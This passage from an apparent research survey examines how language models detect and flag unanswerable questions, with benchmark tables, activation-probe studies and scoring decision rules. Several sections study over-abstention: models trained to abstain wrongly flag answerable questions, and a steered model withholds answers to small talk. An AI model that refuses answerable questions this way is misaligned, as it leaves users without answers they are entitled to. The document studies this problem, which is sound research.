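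Models of similar size differed widely. The table shows two groups, one of about 30 billion parameters and one of 70 to 80 billion, with thinking switched off where possible. The false-flag and flag rates are from tests in which each model received five retrieved passages.

| Model | Recall without passages | Recall with passages | False-flag rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 4.3% | 28.0% |
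| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0% | 71.3% | 1.6% | 22.5% |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 9.3% | 56.3% | 4.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.0% | 52.3% | 1.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 36.0% | 1.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% | 2.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 0.6% | 4.3% |

When the models are given passages, recall in the smaller group ranges from 36% to 83%. Some of this spread is a difference in skill. Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3 wrongly flagged the same share of answerable questions, but Gemma's recall on unanswerable ones was 27 points higher. The gap in the larger group is even wider, but the two models there are less alike than their sizes suggest, because Qwen3-Next uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token.

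The scoring may exaggerate both gaps, because these figures leave out premise denials, which were common from Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next. Gemma 4 31B also had an advantage, because an unanswerable question entered the test only if that model judged that the older pages didn't answer it. This filter favours questions that Gemma 4 31B can recognize as unanswerable. Gemma 3 27B wasn't used to filter the questions, but its recall was still 19 points higher than Qwen3 32B's.

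The ranking changed when the models received no passages. Qwen3 32B had the highest recall in the smaller group, at 21%, and Gemma 4 31B had one of the lowest, at 6%. A model that rarely flags questions in one setting may flag them often in another, so a single test can't show whether a model is generally cautious or rash.

Models from the same developer can also behave differently. With passages, recall was 35% for Qwen3 8B and 52% for Qwen3 14B. It was about 51% for Qwen3 4B and 52% for Qwen3 235B, although those two are much further apart in size, with the larger almost 60 times the size of the smaller.

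Proprietary models showed the same variety. Without passages, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini flagged none of the 300 unanswerable questions and GPT-5 mini flagged 43%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 45%, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash flagged 4%. With passages, the rates rose to 33% for GPT-4.1 mini, 70% for GPT-5 mini, 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 71% for Gemini 3 Flash. The test includes no Anthropic models and only the smaller, cheaper proprietary models from OpenAI and Google, so these rates may not hold for the companies' strongest systems.

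## Why is it hard to tell that a question has no answer?

A reader may need only one sentence of a text to see that it answers a question, but has to check the whole text to conclude that it doesn't, including for answers that combine two parts of it. Texts on the right subject also tend to contain something that resembles an answer. Models can therefore differ in how well they detect that an answer is missing. They can also differ in how often they flag the missing answers they detect, and researchers have found models that detect far more than they flag.

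When a question comes on its own, there is no text to check for an answer. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, gives an example he attributes to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, though he can't remember where he came across it. Someone asks a friend whether the President is sitting or standing right now. The friend has no idea, and the questioner replies, "Think harder." The friend knows that thinking harder won't help, but it isn't easy to explain how the friend knows this.

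### The plausible wrong answer

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, introduced SQuAD 2.0. One of its paragraphs, about the US Endangered Species Act, lists a bird conservation act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It adds that these later laws cost society little and met little opposition. One of the unanswerable questions is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A careful reader might go through these steps:

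1. The paragraph mentions a treaty from 1937, but only describes what it prohibited.
2. The name of a law, the Bald Eagle Protection Act, comes a few words later, but it belongs to 1940.
3. No other sentence names the treaty, so the question has no answer here.

A model that picks the nearest name of the right kind will output "Bald Eagle Protection Act". For another question, about which laws faced significant opposition, the tempting answer is "later laws". The only sign that this is wrong is that the question has "significant" where the passage has "little".

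Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write such traps. The workers saw a full Wikipedia article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer of the right type. The workers also saw existing answerable questions, so that theirs would look similar. The result was 53,775 unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues then examined 100 of them by hand:

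| What makes the question unanswerable | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A different name, number or date | 21% | The text cites a third assessment report, and the question asks about the fourth |
| An antonym | 20% | An extinction let rainforests spread, and the question asks which one made them decline |
| A detail that conflicts with the text | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what was free unconditionally |
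| An added or removed negation | 9% | Pharmacies outsource some work, and the question asks what they have never outsourced |
| A condition that nothing in the text meets | 4% | Troops left a city and came back, and the question asks when they left for good |
| Other information that the text lacks | 24% | The text covers the cause of the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered the bacterium |
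| Nothing: the question has an answer | 7% | |

In the first four rows, which make up 65% of the sample, a model can often tell that a question has no answer by comparing it with one sentence and noticing the changed detail. That doesn't work for the JDocQA question about an oil overflow, because the page contains the right heading and nothing that conflicts with the question. Models may therefore achieve high recall on SQuAD 2.0 in large part by spotting altered details. According to *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), Yatskar found in 2019 that the dataset's unanswerable questions were generally easy to detect.

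The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were hard for the systems of 2018. The strongest system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD, which has only answerable questions, and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. The scoring is the same as in the previous section, so a correct flag earns full marks. People scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0, and a program that flagged every question would have scored 48.9, so the system was closer to that program than to people. About half of the system's wrong answers on unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that the crowdworkers had marked, as did about half of people's.

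Later models closed the gap. A large BERT model scored 81.0 in tests from 2021, and the large RoBERTa model in the previous section averaged about 85. In 2023, Tran and colleagues wrote that recent models surpassed people on these questions.

Each of the 2018 systems also calculated the probability that a question was unanswerable, and flagged the question if that probability exceeded a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each system to give the best score on the development set. The Japanese models had no adjustable threshold, so their training determined how readily they flagged questions.

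### Success on one dataset transfers poorly

Tran and colleagues made a different kind of unanswerable question, using a procedure called AGent. For each answerable question in SQuAD, a program retrieved ten other paragraphs that shared many of the question's distinctive words. The team ran six fine-tuned models on the new question-paragraph pairs and kept those that at least two models treated as answerable. After another filter to remove pairs that did have an answer, experts estimated that 6% of the rest were mistakes. The team also applied AGent to HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph.

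They fine-tuned the six BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT models from the previous section on each dataset in turn. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Fine-tuned on | Recall, SQuAD 2.0 | Recall, AGent questions from SQuAD | Recall, Google queries | Score on answerable SQuAD questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2% | 49.4% | 60.6% | 84.6 |
| AGent questions from SQuAD | 29.6% | 81.4% | 78.7% | 87.0 |
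| AGent questions from HotpotQA | 46.1% | 87.6% | 84.2% | 59.1 |

Models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 flagged 79% of its unanswerable questions but only 49% of the new ones. This fall is exaggerated because the new questions were selected from those that models of the same six types had failed on. But selection can't explain why models fine-tuned on the new questions fell from 81% on those to 30% on SQuAD 2.0, because nobody had filtered the SQuAD 2.0 questions that way. The bottom row is harder to interpret. Those models had the highest recall on two of the three sets, but their low score on answerable questions suggests that they also flagged many of those.

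Models seem to learn different cues depending on how a dataset's unanswerable questions were made. In SQuAD 2.0, a detail of the question conflicts with the paragraph. In AGent's questions, an important word is often missing from the paragraph, and a model can learn to flag questions for that reason alone. Misspellings can help test for this, because a misspelled word won't match the paragraph either. Tran and colleagues put typing errors into answerable SQuAD questions, as in "What Souh African law recongized two typ es of schools?" With up to four words misspelled, the score of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned only on answerable questions fell from 92.2 to 71.9. The score fell from 86.1 to 56.8 for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 and from 88.6 to 34.5 for one fine-tuned on AGent's questions. Tran and colleagues did not establish why, but the models would show this pattern if they wrongly flagged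 questions because of unmatched words.

Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) ran an even simpler test in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* They fine-tuned a large BERT model on SQuAD 2.0, where it flagged 78.4% of the unanswerable questions. They then gave it single sentences from news texts, with questions about when or where something happened. For "He was arrested for his crimes", the question was when the arrest took place. The sentence contains no date or time, yet the model flagged only 28.5% of such questions. When the sentence gave a time or place for something else, the model flagged 20.8%.

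Sulem and colleagues also tried training the model on about 393,000 pairs of sentences before the same fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0. Each pair was labelled according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Recall on the questions without a competing time or place rose from 28.5% to 75.6%, and on those with one from 20.8% to 46.4%. When the labels recorded only whether the sentences contradicted each other, the figures were 47.2% and 26.0%, so examples labelled "neither" seem to have mattered. On SQuAD 2.0, recall rose only from 78.4% to 79.2%. Earlier training can greatly change how often a model flags questions after the same fine-tuning, and the change may not show on questions like those it was fine-tuned on. The extra stage was not pretraining, but the result makes Onami and colleagues' suspicion more credible.

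Questions from real users are unanswerable for still other reasons. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 such questions in six languages. Some could be answered from the web but not from the supplied article, while others were too vague or assumed something false.

Yes/no questions pose a particular difficulty because missing information can look like a "no". *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) gives the example "Do US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia?", paired with a passage that never mentions Australia. The question comes from BoolQ, a dataset that labels every question yes or no, but annotators judged 13% of the BoolQ questions they saw to be unanswerable.

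Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022) tried to measure this difficulty in *Yes, No or IDK*. They added unanswerable questions to BoolQ by pairing questions with other passages that shared many nouns and verbs. A large BERT model's accuracy fell from 72.9% when it could answer only "yes" or "no" to 33.6% when it could also answer "I don't know". This drop is probably weak evidence about yes/no questions, because the model scored about what we would expect if fine-tuning had simply taught it to flag every question. Flagging everything would have scored about 33% on this set, where a third of the questions were unanswerable, and 52% on a second set, where the model scored 52.0%. Always answering "yes" would have scored higher on the first set, at roughly 41%. Fine-tuning the model on SQuAD 2.0 beforehand raised its accuracy only to 35.3% on the first set and lowered it to 44.2% on the second.

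### Why low confidence is a poor substitute

One shortcut is to skip the training and have a model abstain whenever its confidence in its answer is low. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested how well this works, using BERT fine-tuned on the original SQuAD. For each question, the model assigns a probability to every phrase in the passage, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

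Kamath and colleagues counted a question as flagged as unanswerable if the model's confidence fell below a threshold, which they chose to give the best results on SQuAD 2.0. The model handled 53.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.9% for a baseline that treats every question alike. A separate program, trained to predict the model's errors from its probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer, reached 54.0%.

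The arithmetic of the probabilities helps explain this. Across all the phrases in the passage they must add up to 1, whether or not any phrase is correct:

Σ *p*(phrase | question, passage) = 1.

The model therefore estimates which phrase is the answer, assuming that there is one. If the Bald Eagle Protection Act is the only good candidate for the name of the treaty, it can receive most of the probability even though the question has no answer. On an answerable question, two wordings of the correct answer can split the probability, which lowers the confidence in each. Accuracy at a given confidence also varies between datasets. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on other datasets.

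Training on unanswerable questions also didn't help much with knowing when an answer to an answerable question would be wrong. This is a separate problem, because a model may be unable to answer a question that the text does answer, and it may be confident about one that the text doesn't. Kamath and colleagues mixed SQuAD questions with questions from other datasets, all of them answerable, and had the model answer a growing share of them, starting with those it was most confident about. They summarized the error rate over all shares in one number, where lower is better. It was 20.54 for the model fine-tuned on the original SQuAD and 20.81 for one fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, which adds more than 43,000 unanswerable questions to the training set. With the error-predicting program, the figures were 18.47 and 18.38.

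A model that has learned a set phrase such as "not mentioned in the text" can assign some probability to that phrase, which Kamath and colleagues' main model could not do. But whether the phrase ends up more probable than the candidate answers depends on how readily the model flags questions as unanswerable, as well as on the evidence.

### Detecting without flagging

A language model calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns input into output. Researchers can check whether these numbers differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, regardless of what the model outputs.

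Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested three models already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They took the activations from each model's last layer as it produced its first token, and trained a linear classifier on those from 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "unanswerable" if the total is high enough. They also compared the models' outputs under a plain prompt and one hinting that some questions might have no answer.

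The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for unanswerable questions. The classifier figures are for the plain prompt. MuSiQue contains questions that require facts from several paragraphs.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0, plain prompt | SQuAD 2.0, hint | SQuAD 2.0, classifier | MuSiQue, plain prompt | MuSiQue, hint | MuSiQue, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL (11B) | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
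| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | – | – | 57.4 | – | – |

Under the plain prompt, the models rarely flagged a MuSiQue question, but the classifiers could identify the unanswerable ones from the models' activations on the same prompt. With a hint, the models flagged many of the unanswerable questions, but their scores on answerable questions fell by an average of 8.3 points. Slobodkin and colleagues report similar results for Google queries. The F1 scores after the hint were 84 to 86, only a few points above the 81.6 that flagging every question would score, because so many of those questions are unanswerable.

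A classifier can detect information in a model's activations that doesn't affect the model's output. To test whether Flan-UL2 uses the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, Slobodkin and colleagues altered its activations on SQuAD 2.0 so that no linear classifier could tell the two apart. The F1 score of the model's own flags fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model had been using at least some of that information.

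Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler method on two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. At each layer, and at several token positions just before the response, they subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones:

**v** = mean(**h** | unanswerable) − mean(**h** | answerable).

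Each difference is a direction in the space of activations. They added each one to the model's activations in turn and kept the direction **v**\* that most increased the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The score of a new question is its activations' projection on that direction,

*φ* = **h** · **v**\* / |**v**\*|,

and the method classes the question as unanswerable if *φ* exceeds a threshold.

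Averaged over four datasets, the direction's recall was 83.6% for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma, higher than when the models were simply prompted. A trained classifier did slightly better, at 87.0% and 86.4%. But on datasets other than the one used to build it, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2%, against 7.4% for the direction. Most of the direction's loss came from the threshold, because its scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions in every dataset but the best threshold varied. When the threshold was reset for each dataset, the same direction performed within 2.6% of one built on that dataset. Badly placed thresholds on a usable signal could also explain some of the poor transfer between older datasets, though nobody has tested those BERT models this way.

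Lavi and colleagues could also change how often the models flagged questions. When they added twice the normalized direction to the activations, the models hardly distinguished the two kinds of question, flagging 96.8% of unanswerable ones and 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted it, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%. The signal-detection criterion *c*, which is lower when models flag more readily, was about 1.5 with the direction subtracted and −1.8 with it added.

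This makes the direction a less clean measure of detection than it appears from the recall figures. Lavi and colleagues selected it for its effect on the output, and every prompt told the model that it could respond "unanswerable", so the direction may partly reflect that the model is about to flag the question. Slobodkin and colleagues' classifiers are better evidence of detection without flagging, because they worked when the prompt did not mention unanswerable questions and the models mostly answered them. Incorrect labels also limit both studies. Lavi and colleagues checked 100 of their method's errors and found that the dataset's label was wrong in 26.

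### The same gap in reasoning models

A reasoning model's written steps sometimes show it identifying the flaw in a question. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems that lacked necessary information or had other flaws. One problem asked for the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗ but never defined the operation. The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, and they did so on 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In other cases they invented the missing facts or repeated their reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information.

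Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had never reached a conclusion, the model abstained correctly at one of these points. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, but this is weaker evidence because the request told them that the problem was unanswerable. Linear classifiers don't require telling the model this, and by the end of the reasoning they identified unsolvable problems from the activations with over 80% accuracy for most of the models.

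The team then used such classifiers to monitor the models as they reasoned, and guided them toward abstaining when the signal appeared. Two of the five models have 8 billion parameters, so they can be compared at equal size. Without the intervention, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the unsolvable problems and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 47%. With it, the rates were 61% and 75%, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 14. Accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than 3 points for all five models, which suggests that the intervention did not just make them flag every problem as unsolvable. Roughly half of the original gap seems to have come from how the two models used a signal that both had.

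### Detection or threshold?

Slobodkin and colleagues' MuSiQue results show the same thing more directly. Given the hint, the three models had F1 scores ranging from 54 to 75, but classifiers using their activations under the plain prompt all scored between 76 and 78. The activations were therefore about equally informative, even though the models' outputs differed widely. On SQuAD 2.0, OPT-IML trailed the other two models by about 7 points on both measures, so the difference there may be in how well the models detect unanswerable questions.

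The rough estimates for JDocQA also suggest that models differ in both detection and the threshold for flagging. The smallest rinna model flagged questions almost at random, which suggests weak detection. OpenCALM-7B may have detected as many unanswerable questions as the models with higher recall, but had a higher threshold for using the set phrase.

To explain a difference in detection, pretraining would have to supply the reading skill needed to notice that something is missing, whereas a difference in threshold would only require it to make phrases like "not mentioned in the text" more or less probable as a response. The activation studies can't show which of these pretraining does, because all of their models had also been through later training. A linear classifier fitted to each of the nine fine-tuned Japanese models would show whether OpenCALM and weblab-10B missed the unanswerable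 questions or detected them and answered anyway.

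## Why does learning to flag often lower accuracy on other questions?

A model can rarely rule out that a text contains an answer, so a model that learns to flag questions will also flag some that it would have answered correctly. Onami and colleagues write that predicting which questions are unanswerable "often affects the overall performance". Whether the total score rises or falls depends on how many questions have no answer, how well the model distinguishes them from the rest, and how accurate its answers were before it learned to flag.

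### When a flag pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, one point for flagging an unanswerable question, and nothing otherwise. For a given question, let *q* be the probability that it is unanswerable and *p* the probability that the model's best answer is right. Flagging earns *q* points on average and answering earns *p*, so the model should flag when

***q* > *p*.**

The probability *p* already allows for the chance that there is no answer. If the model would be right with probability *s* on a question that does have one, then *p* = (1 − *q*)*s*, and the rule becomes *q* > *s*/(1 + *s*). A model with an *s* of 30% should flag a question once the chance that it is unanswerable passes 23%, while a model with an *s* of 80% should do so only above 44%. Weaker models therefore have good reason to flag more readily. Even a model that follows the rule perfectly loses some right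 answers. If ten questions each have a 50% chance of being unanswerable and a 40% chance that the best answer is right, flagging all ten earns, on average, five points and loses the four that answering would have earned.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 150 of them unanswerable, and a model that used to answer everything is trained to flag. It now flags half of the unanswerable questions, which gains it 75 points, but also 12% of the answerable ones, or 102 questions. It loses a point for each of those 102 that it would have answered correctly.

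| | 30% would have been right | 80% would have been right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | +75 | +75 |
| Right answers lost | −31 | −82 |
| Change in score | +44 | −7 |
| Change in score if each wrong answer costs one point | +191 | +89 |

The break-even accuracy is 74%, so the same flagging behavior helps a weak model overall and slightly hurts a strong one. On the answerable questions alone, both models lose accuracy, the weak one by 3.6 percentage points and the strong one by 9.6.

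The bottom row of the table uses a different scoring rule. Many tests treat a wrong answer as no worse than a false flag, although an invented answer can do more harm. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and a false flag costs nothing, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, and the model should flag when

***q* > *p* − *k*(1 − *p*).**

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model that is 60% sure of its answer should flag when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 20%. Flagging is then worthwhile even for the strong model in the example, because many of its flags also avoid the penalty for a wrong answer.

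Some scoring rules give no points even for a correct flag. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right, *p*, is at least *k*/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the penalty for a wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer questions from a collection of documents, sets *k* at 4, for a threshold of 80%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in the instructions. A threshold of 90%, for example, corresponds to a penalty of nine points. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule provides an incentive and doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right.

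### JDocQA with and without unanswerable training questions

Onami and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the nine models without unanswerable questions. Comparing the two versions of each model shows how learning to flag affected its accuracy on other questions. JDocQA's scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the simple rule applies. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without unanswerable training questions, then with them. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, using the same method as the earlier recall figures.

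| Model | Right on answerable yes/no questions (of 146) | Right on all answerable short-answer questions (of 496) | Unanswerable short-answer questions caught (of 59) | Average score, whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM Base 7B | 116 → 105 | 172 → 162 | 0 → 29 | 25.7 → 29.7 |
| StableLM Instruct 7B | 119 → 111 | 180 → 165 | 0 → 29 | 26.3 → 29.6 |
| rinna 1B | 87 → 94 | 109 → 115 | 0 → 13 | 17.6 → 20.5 |
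| rinna 336M | 107 → 96 | 125 → 115 | 0 → 14 | 17.8 → 19.4 |
| OpenCALM-7B | 71 → 68 | 98 → 100 | 0 → 16 | 17.0 → 18.3 |
| rinna 4B | 117 → 91 | 151 → 116 | 0 → 27 | 23.0 → 23.0 |
| PLaMo-13B | 109 → 74 | 147 → 99 | 0 → 27 | 21.1 → 20.3 |
| weblab-10B | 88 → 74 | 116 → 102 | 0 → 15 | 18.0 → 16.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 125 → 95 | 179 → 148 | 0 → 25 | 28.3 → 27.0 |

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data lowered accuracy on answerable yes/no questions from 85.6% to 65.1% for Llama-2 and from 74.7% to 50.7% for PLaMo. On yes/no questions, Llama-2 lost 30 right answers and correctly flagged only 9 unanswerable questions, while PLaMo lost 35 and correctly flagged 17. On factoid and numerical questions, Llama-2 lost one right answer and correctly flagged 16 unanswerable questions. This difference is expected under the decision rule, because without unanswerable training questions, Llama-2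 was right on 86% of the answerable yes/no questions but only 13% of the factoid ones and 19% of the numerical ones. A false flag therefore usually replaced a right answer on yes/no questions but rarely did on factoid ones.

StableLM Base lost 11 right answers on the yes/no questions and caught 14 unanswerable ones. Over all the short-answer questions, it caught about as many as Llama-2, so most of the difference between the two models comes from the answerable questions. The same contrast appears on the answerable open-ended questions, where StableLM Base's BLEU score hardly changed (24.1 to 24.3) while Llama-2's fell from 25.5 to 21.9. The scores don't show how many of the lost answers became false flags and how many became wrong answers. Each model was also trained only once, and the full training set had well over a thousand more examples, so small changes in the table mean little.

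Onami and colleagues write that almost all of the models had a higher average when trained with unanswerable questions, except OpenCALM, weblab and Llama-2. But in their table, OpenCALM's average rises on both the test set and the validation set. The three models whose averages fall on the test set are weblab, Llama-2 and PLaMo, so they may have written OpenCALM when they meant PLaMo.

On the validation set, where about 17% of the questions are unanswerable, compared with 12% in the other set, only weblab's score falls. PLaMo gains 3.8 points and Llama-2 gains 0.1. This fits the fact that flagging helps more when more questions are unanswerable, although the two sets may differ in other ways.

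Average scores also leave out part of the benefit. StableLM Instruct correctly flagged the question about Iran's economy in 2016, while the version trained without unanswerable questions wrote a confident paragraph about 18% growth and later US sanctions. JDocQA's scoring penalizes that invented paragraph no more than it would a false flag.

### The cost in other tests

Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. The two Trust-Align models had learned to answer only from retrieved documents. Abstain-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning to output "I don't know" and explain what was missing. All three started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The figures are from the Minecraft test with five retrieved passages.

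| Model | Recall on unanswerable questions | False-flag rate | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | not reported | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | not reported | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 24.5% |

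If each right answer and each correct flag scores one point, Trust-Align 3B gained about 161 points on the unanswerable questions and lost about 185 on the answerable ones. The 7B version gained 98 and lost 234. Abstain-R1 gained 156 and lost only 29, but most of its higher recall on unanswerable questions came from its prompt. The original Qwen2.5-3B already flagged 75.7% of them when given that prompt.

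Thakur and colleagues compared the three models' recall with that of 40 other combinations of model and setting at similar false-flag rates. Training had increased both recall and false flags, but it hadn't given the models better recall than others with similar false-flag rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, matched Abstain-R1's recall with fewer false flags (21.3%). Trust-Align had the highest recall, but its lead was within the margin of error, and it had far more false flags than any other model.

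Trust-Align's false flags also did not fall mainly on questions that were too hard for it. The 3B version flagged 395 answerable questions, and its original model answered 43.2% of those correctly, not much below its 49.1% on all 700 answerable questions. A mismatch between training and test can explain only a small part of the false flags. Trust-Align learned to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, while the Minecraft test also accepts answers from memory, but the search had missed the passage with the answer for only 63 of the 700 questions (9%).

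Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents, so this test also differed from its training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that, in its own tests, the model was more accurate on answerable questions than the original model, with a modest increase in false flags. Both results can be true, because the reinforcement learning may have improved the model's answers to questions like those it trained on.

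A smaller model shows a loss on answerable questions similar to the one in JDocQA. In *Unified Question Answering in Slovene*, Logar and Robnik-Šikonja (2022) fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on five datasets, including a Slovene translation of SQuAD 2.0. The model scored 50.4 on the answerable SQuAD questions, compared with 63.7 for a version trained without unanswerable questions. It wrongly flagged 13% of the answerable questions. If those questions were of average difficulty, false flags account for about 8 of the 13 points lost, and worse answers for the rest.

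Flagging was still worth learning for the Slovene test as a whole, because about half of its SQuAD questions are unanswerable. A model that flagged none of them could score only about 32, while the model that had learned to flag scored 55.5. The loss didn't spread to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, where accuracy was about one point higher with unanswerable questions in the training data than without them. Logar and Robnik-Šikonja tried training on answerable questions first and adding the unanswerable ones later, but the score on answerable SQuAD questions was still only 51.5.

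### Where false flags come from

Fine-tuning can teach a model something close to the decision rule without anyone stating it. Fine-tuning moves the probability of the set phrase toward the share of similar training questions that have no answer. If the model outputs its most probable response, it flags a question when the phrase is more probable than any single answer. On open-ended questions, a correct answer's probability is split among several wordings, while the set phrase has only one wording. The phrase can therefore be the most probable response even when the model would probably have answered correctly.

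Other false flags come from training labels that don't match what the model knows. The *R-Tuning* recipe bases the labels on whether the model answered each question correctly, but a model can get a question wrong because of a formatting error, or right by a lucky guess. An and colleagues looked for such cases with their classifier, which predicts from the activations whether the model will answer correctly. For many questions, the activations lay close to the boundary between the two predictions, in what they call a gray zone, where the classifier did little better than chance. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the quarter of the questions nearest the boundary, its combined score for answering and flagging on TriviaQA was 73.2, compared with 77.6 when they used the quarter farthest from it.

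*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes two further causes. One is spillover between similar questions. Suppose a model knows the capital of Benin but not that of Burkina Faso. Its activations for the two questions may be almost identical, yet it is trained to answer the first and say "I don't know" to the second. Making "I don't know" more probable for Burkina Faso then makes it more probable for Benin too. Zhu and colleagues measured how many of the "I don't know" examples had a cosine similarity above 0.97 (the maximum is 1) with an answerable example, and found substantial overlap for several combinations of model and dataset.

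The other cause is that the "I don't know" labels go out of date during training. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well, then retested it on multiple-choice exam questions where it had given the correct option a probability below one half. That probability had risen for 69% of them. If those questions are labeled "I don't know", the model learns to flag questions it is becoming able to answer. On TriviaQA the share was only 12% to 23%, so this may matter less for questions without answer options. Any rise counted as an improvement, so many of these questions may still have been too hard for the model.

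Spillover may reach beyond factual questions. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that strengthened an internal direction for abstaining, much as Lavi and colleagues did. The share of responses to small-talk openers that withheld an answer rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. A Llama model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context. The experiment changed the activations directly, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning has the same effect.

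Some of the lost accuracy comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from learning to flag. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers alone, without any "I don't know" examples. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly, then the percentage it answered wrongly. Most of the rest are abstentions. CRaFT is the remedy they propose.

| Model and questions | Original | Fine-tuned on answers only | Fine-tuned to abstain | CRaFT |
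|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 48.6 / 44.5 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 55.0 / 38.1 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, exam questions | 45.6 / 52.8 | 46.9 / 53.1 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, exam questions | 66.8 / 33.1 | 69.5 / 30.5 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |

On TriviaQA, Llama-3's accuracy fell 21 points when it learned to abstain, but it also fell 12 points when the model was fine-tuned on answers alone. Llama-2's accuracy fell 13 and 5 points, respectively. A comparison with the original model can therefore overstate how much learning to flag lowers accuracy. JDocQA avoids this problem because it compares two fine-tuned versions of each model.

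### How far the remedies help

CRaFT drops the "I don't know" examples whose questions the model is becoming able to answer. From the rest, it keeps the correct answers the model was most certain of and the "I don't know" examples it was least certain of. This should reduce false flags, but in seven of Zhu and colleagues' eight comparisons, the model gave fewer correct answers than with ordinary training to abstain. The number of wrong answers did fall.

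Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report a higher overall score in all eight comparisons. Their formula simplifies to the share of right answers minus *k* times the share of wrong ones, where *k* is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. For Llama-3 on the exam questions, a right answer therefore adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts about two. CRaFT scores higher than ordinary training there only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.9 points. It suits a user who minds wrong answers more than missing ones, but it doesn't recover the lost answers.

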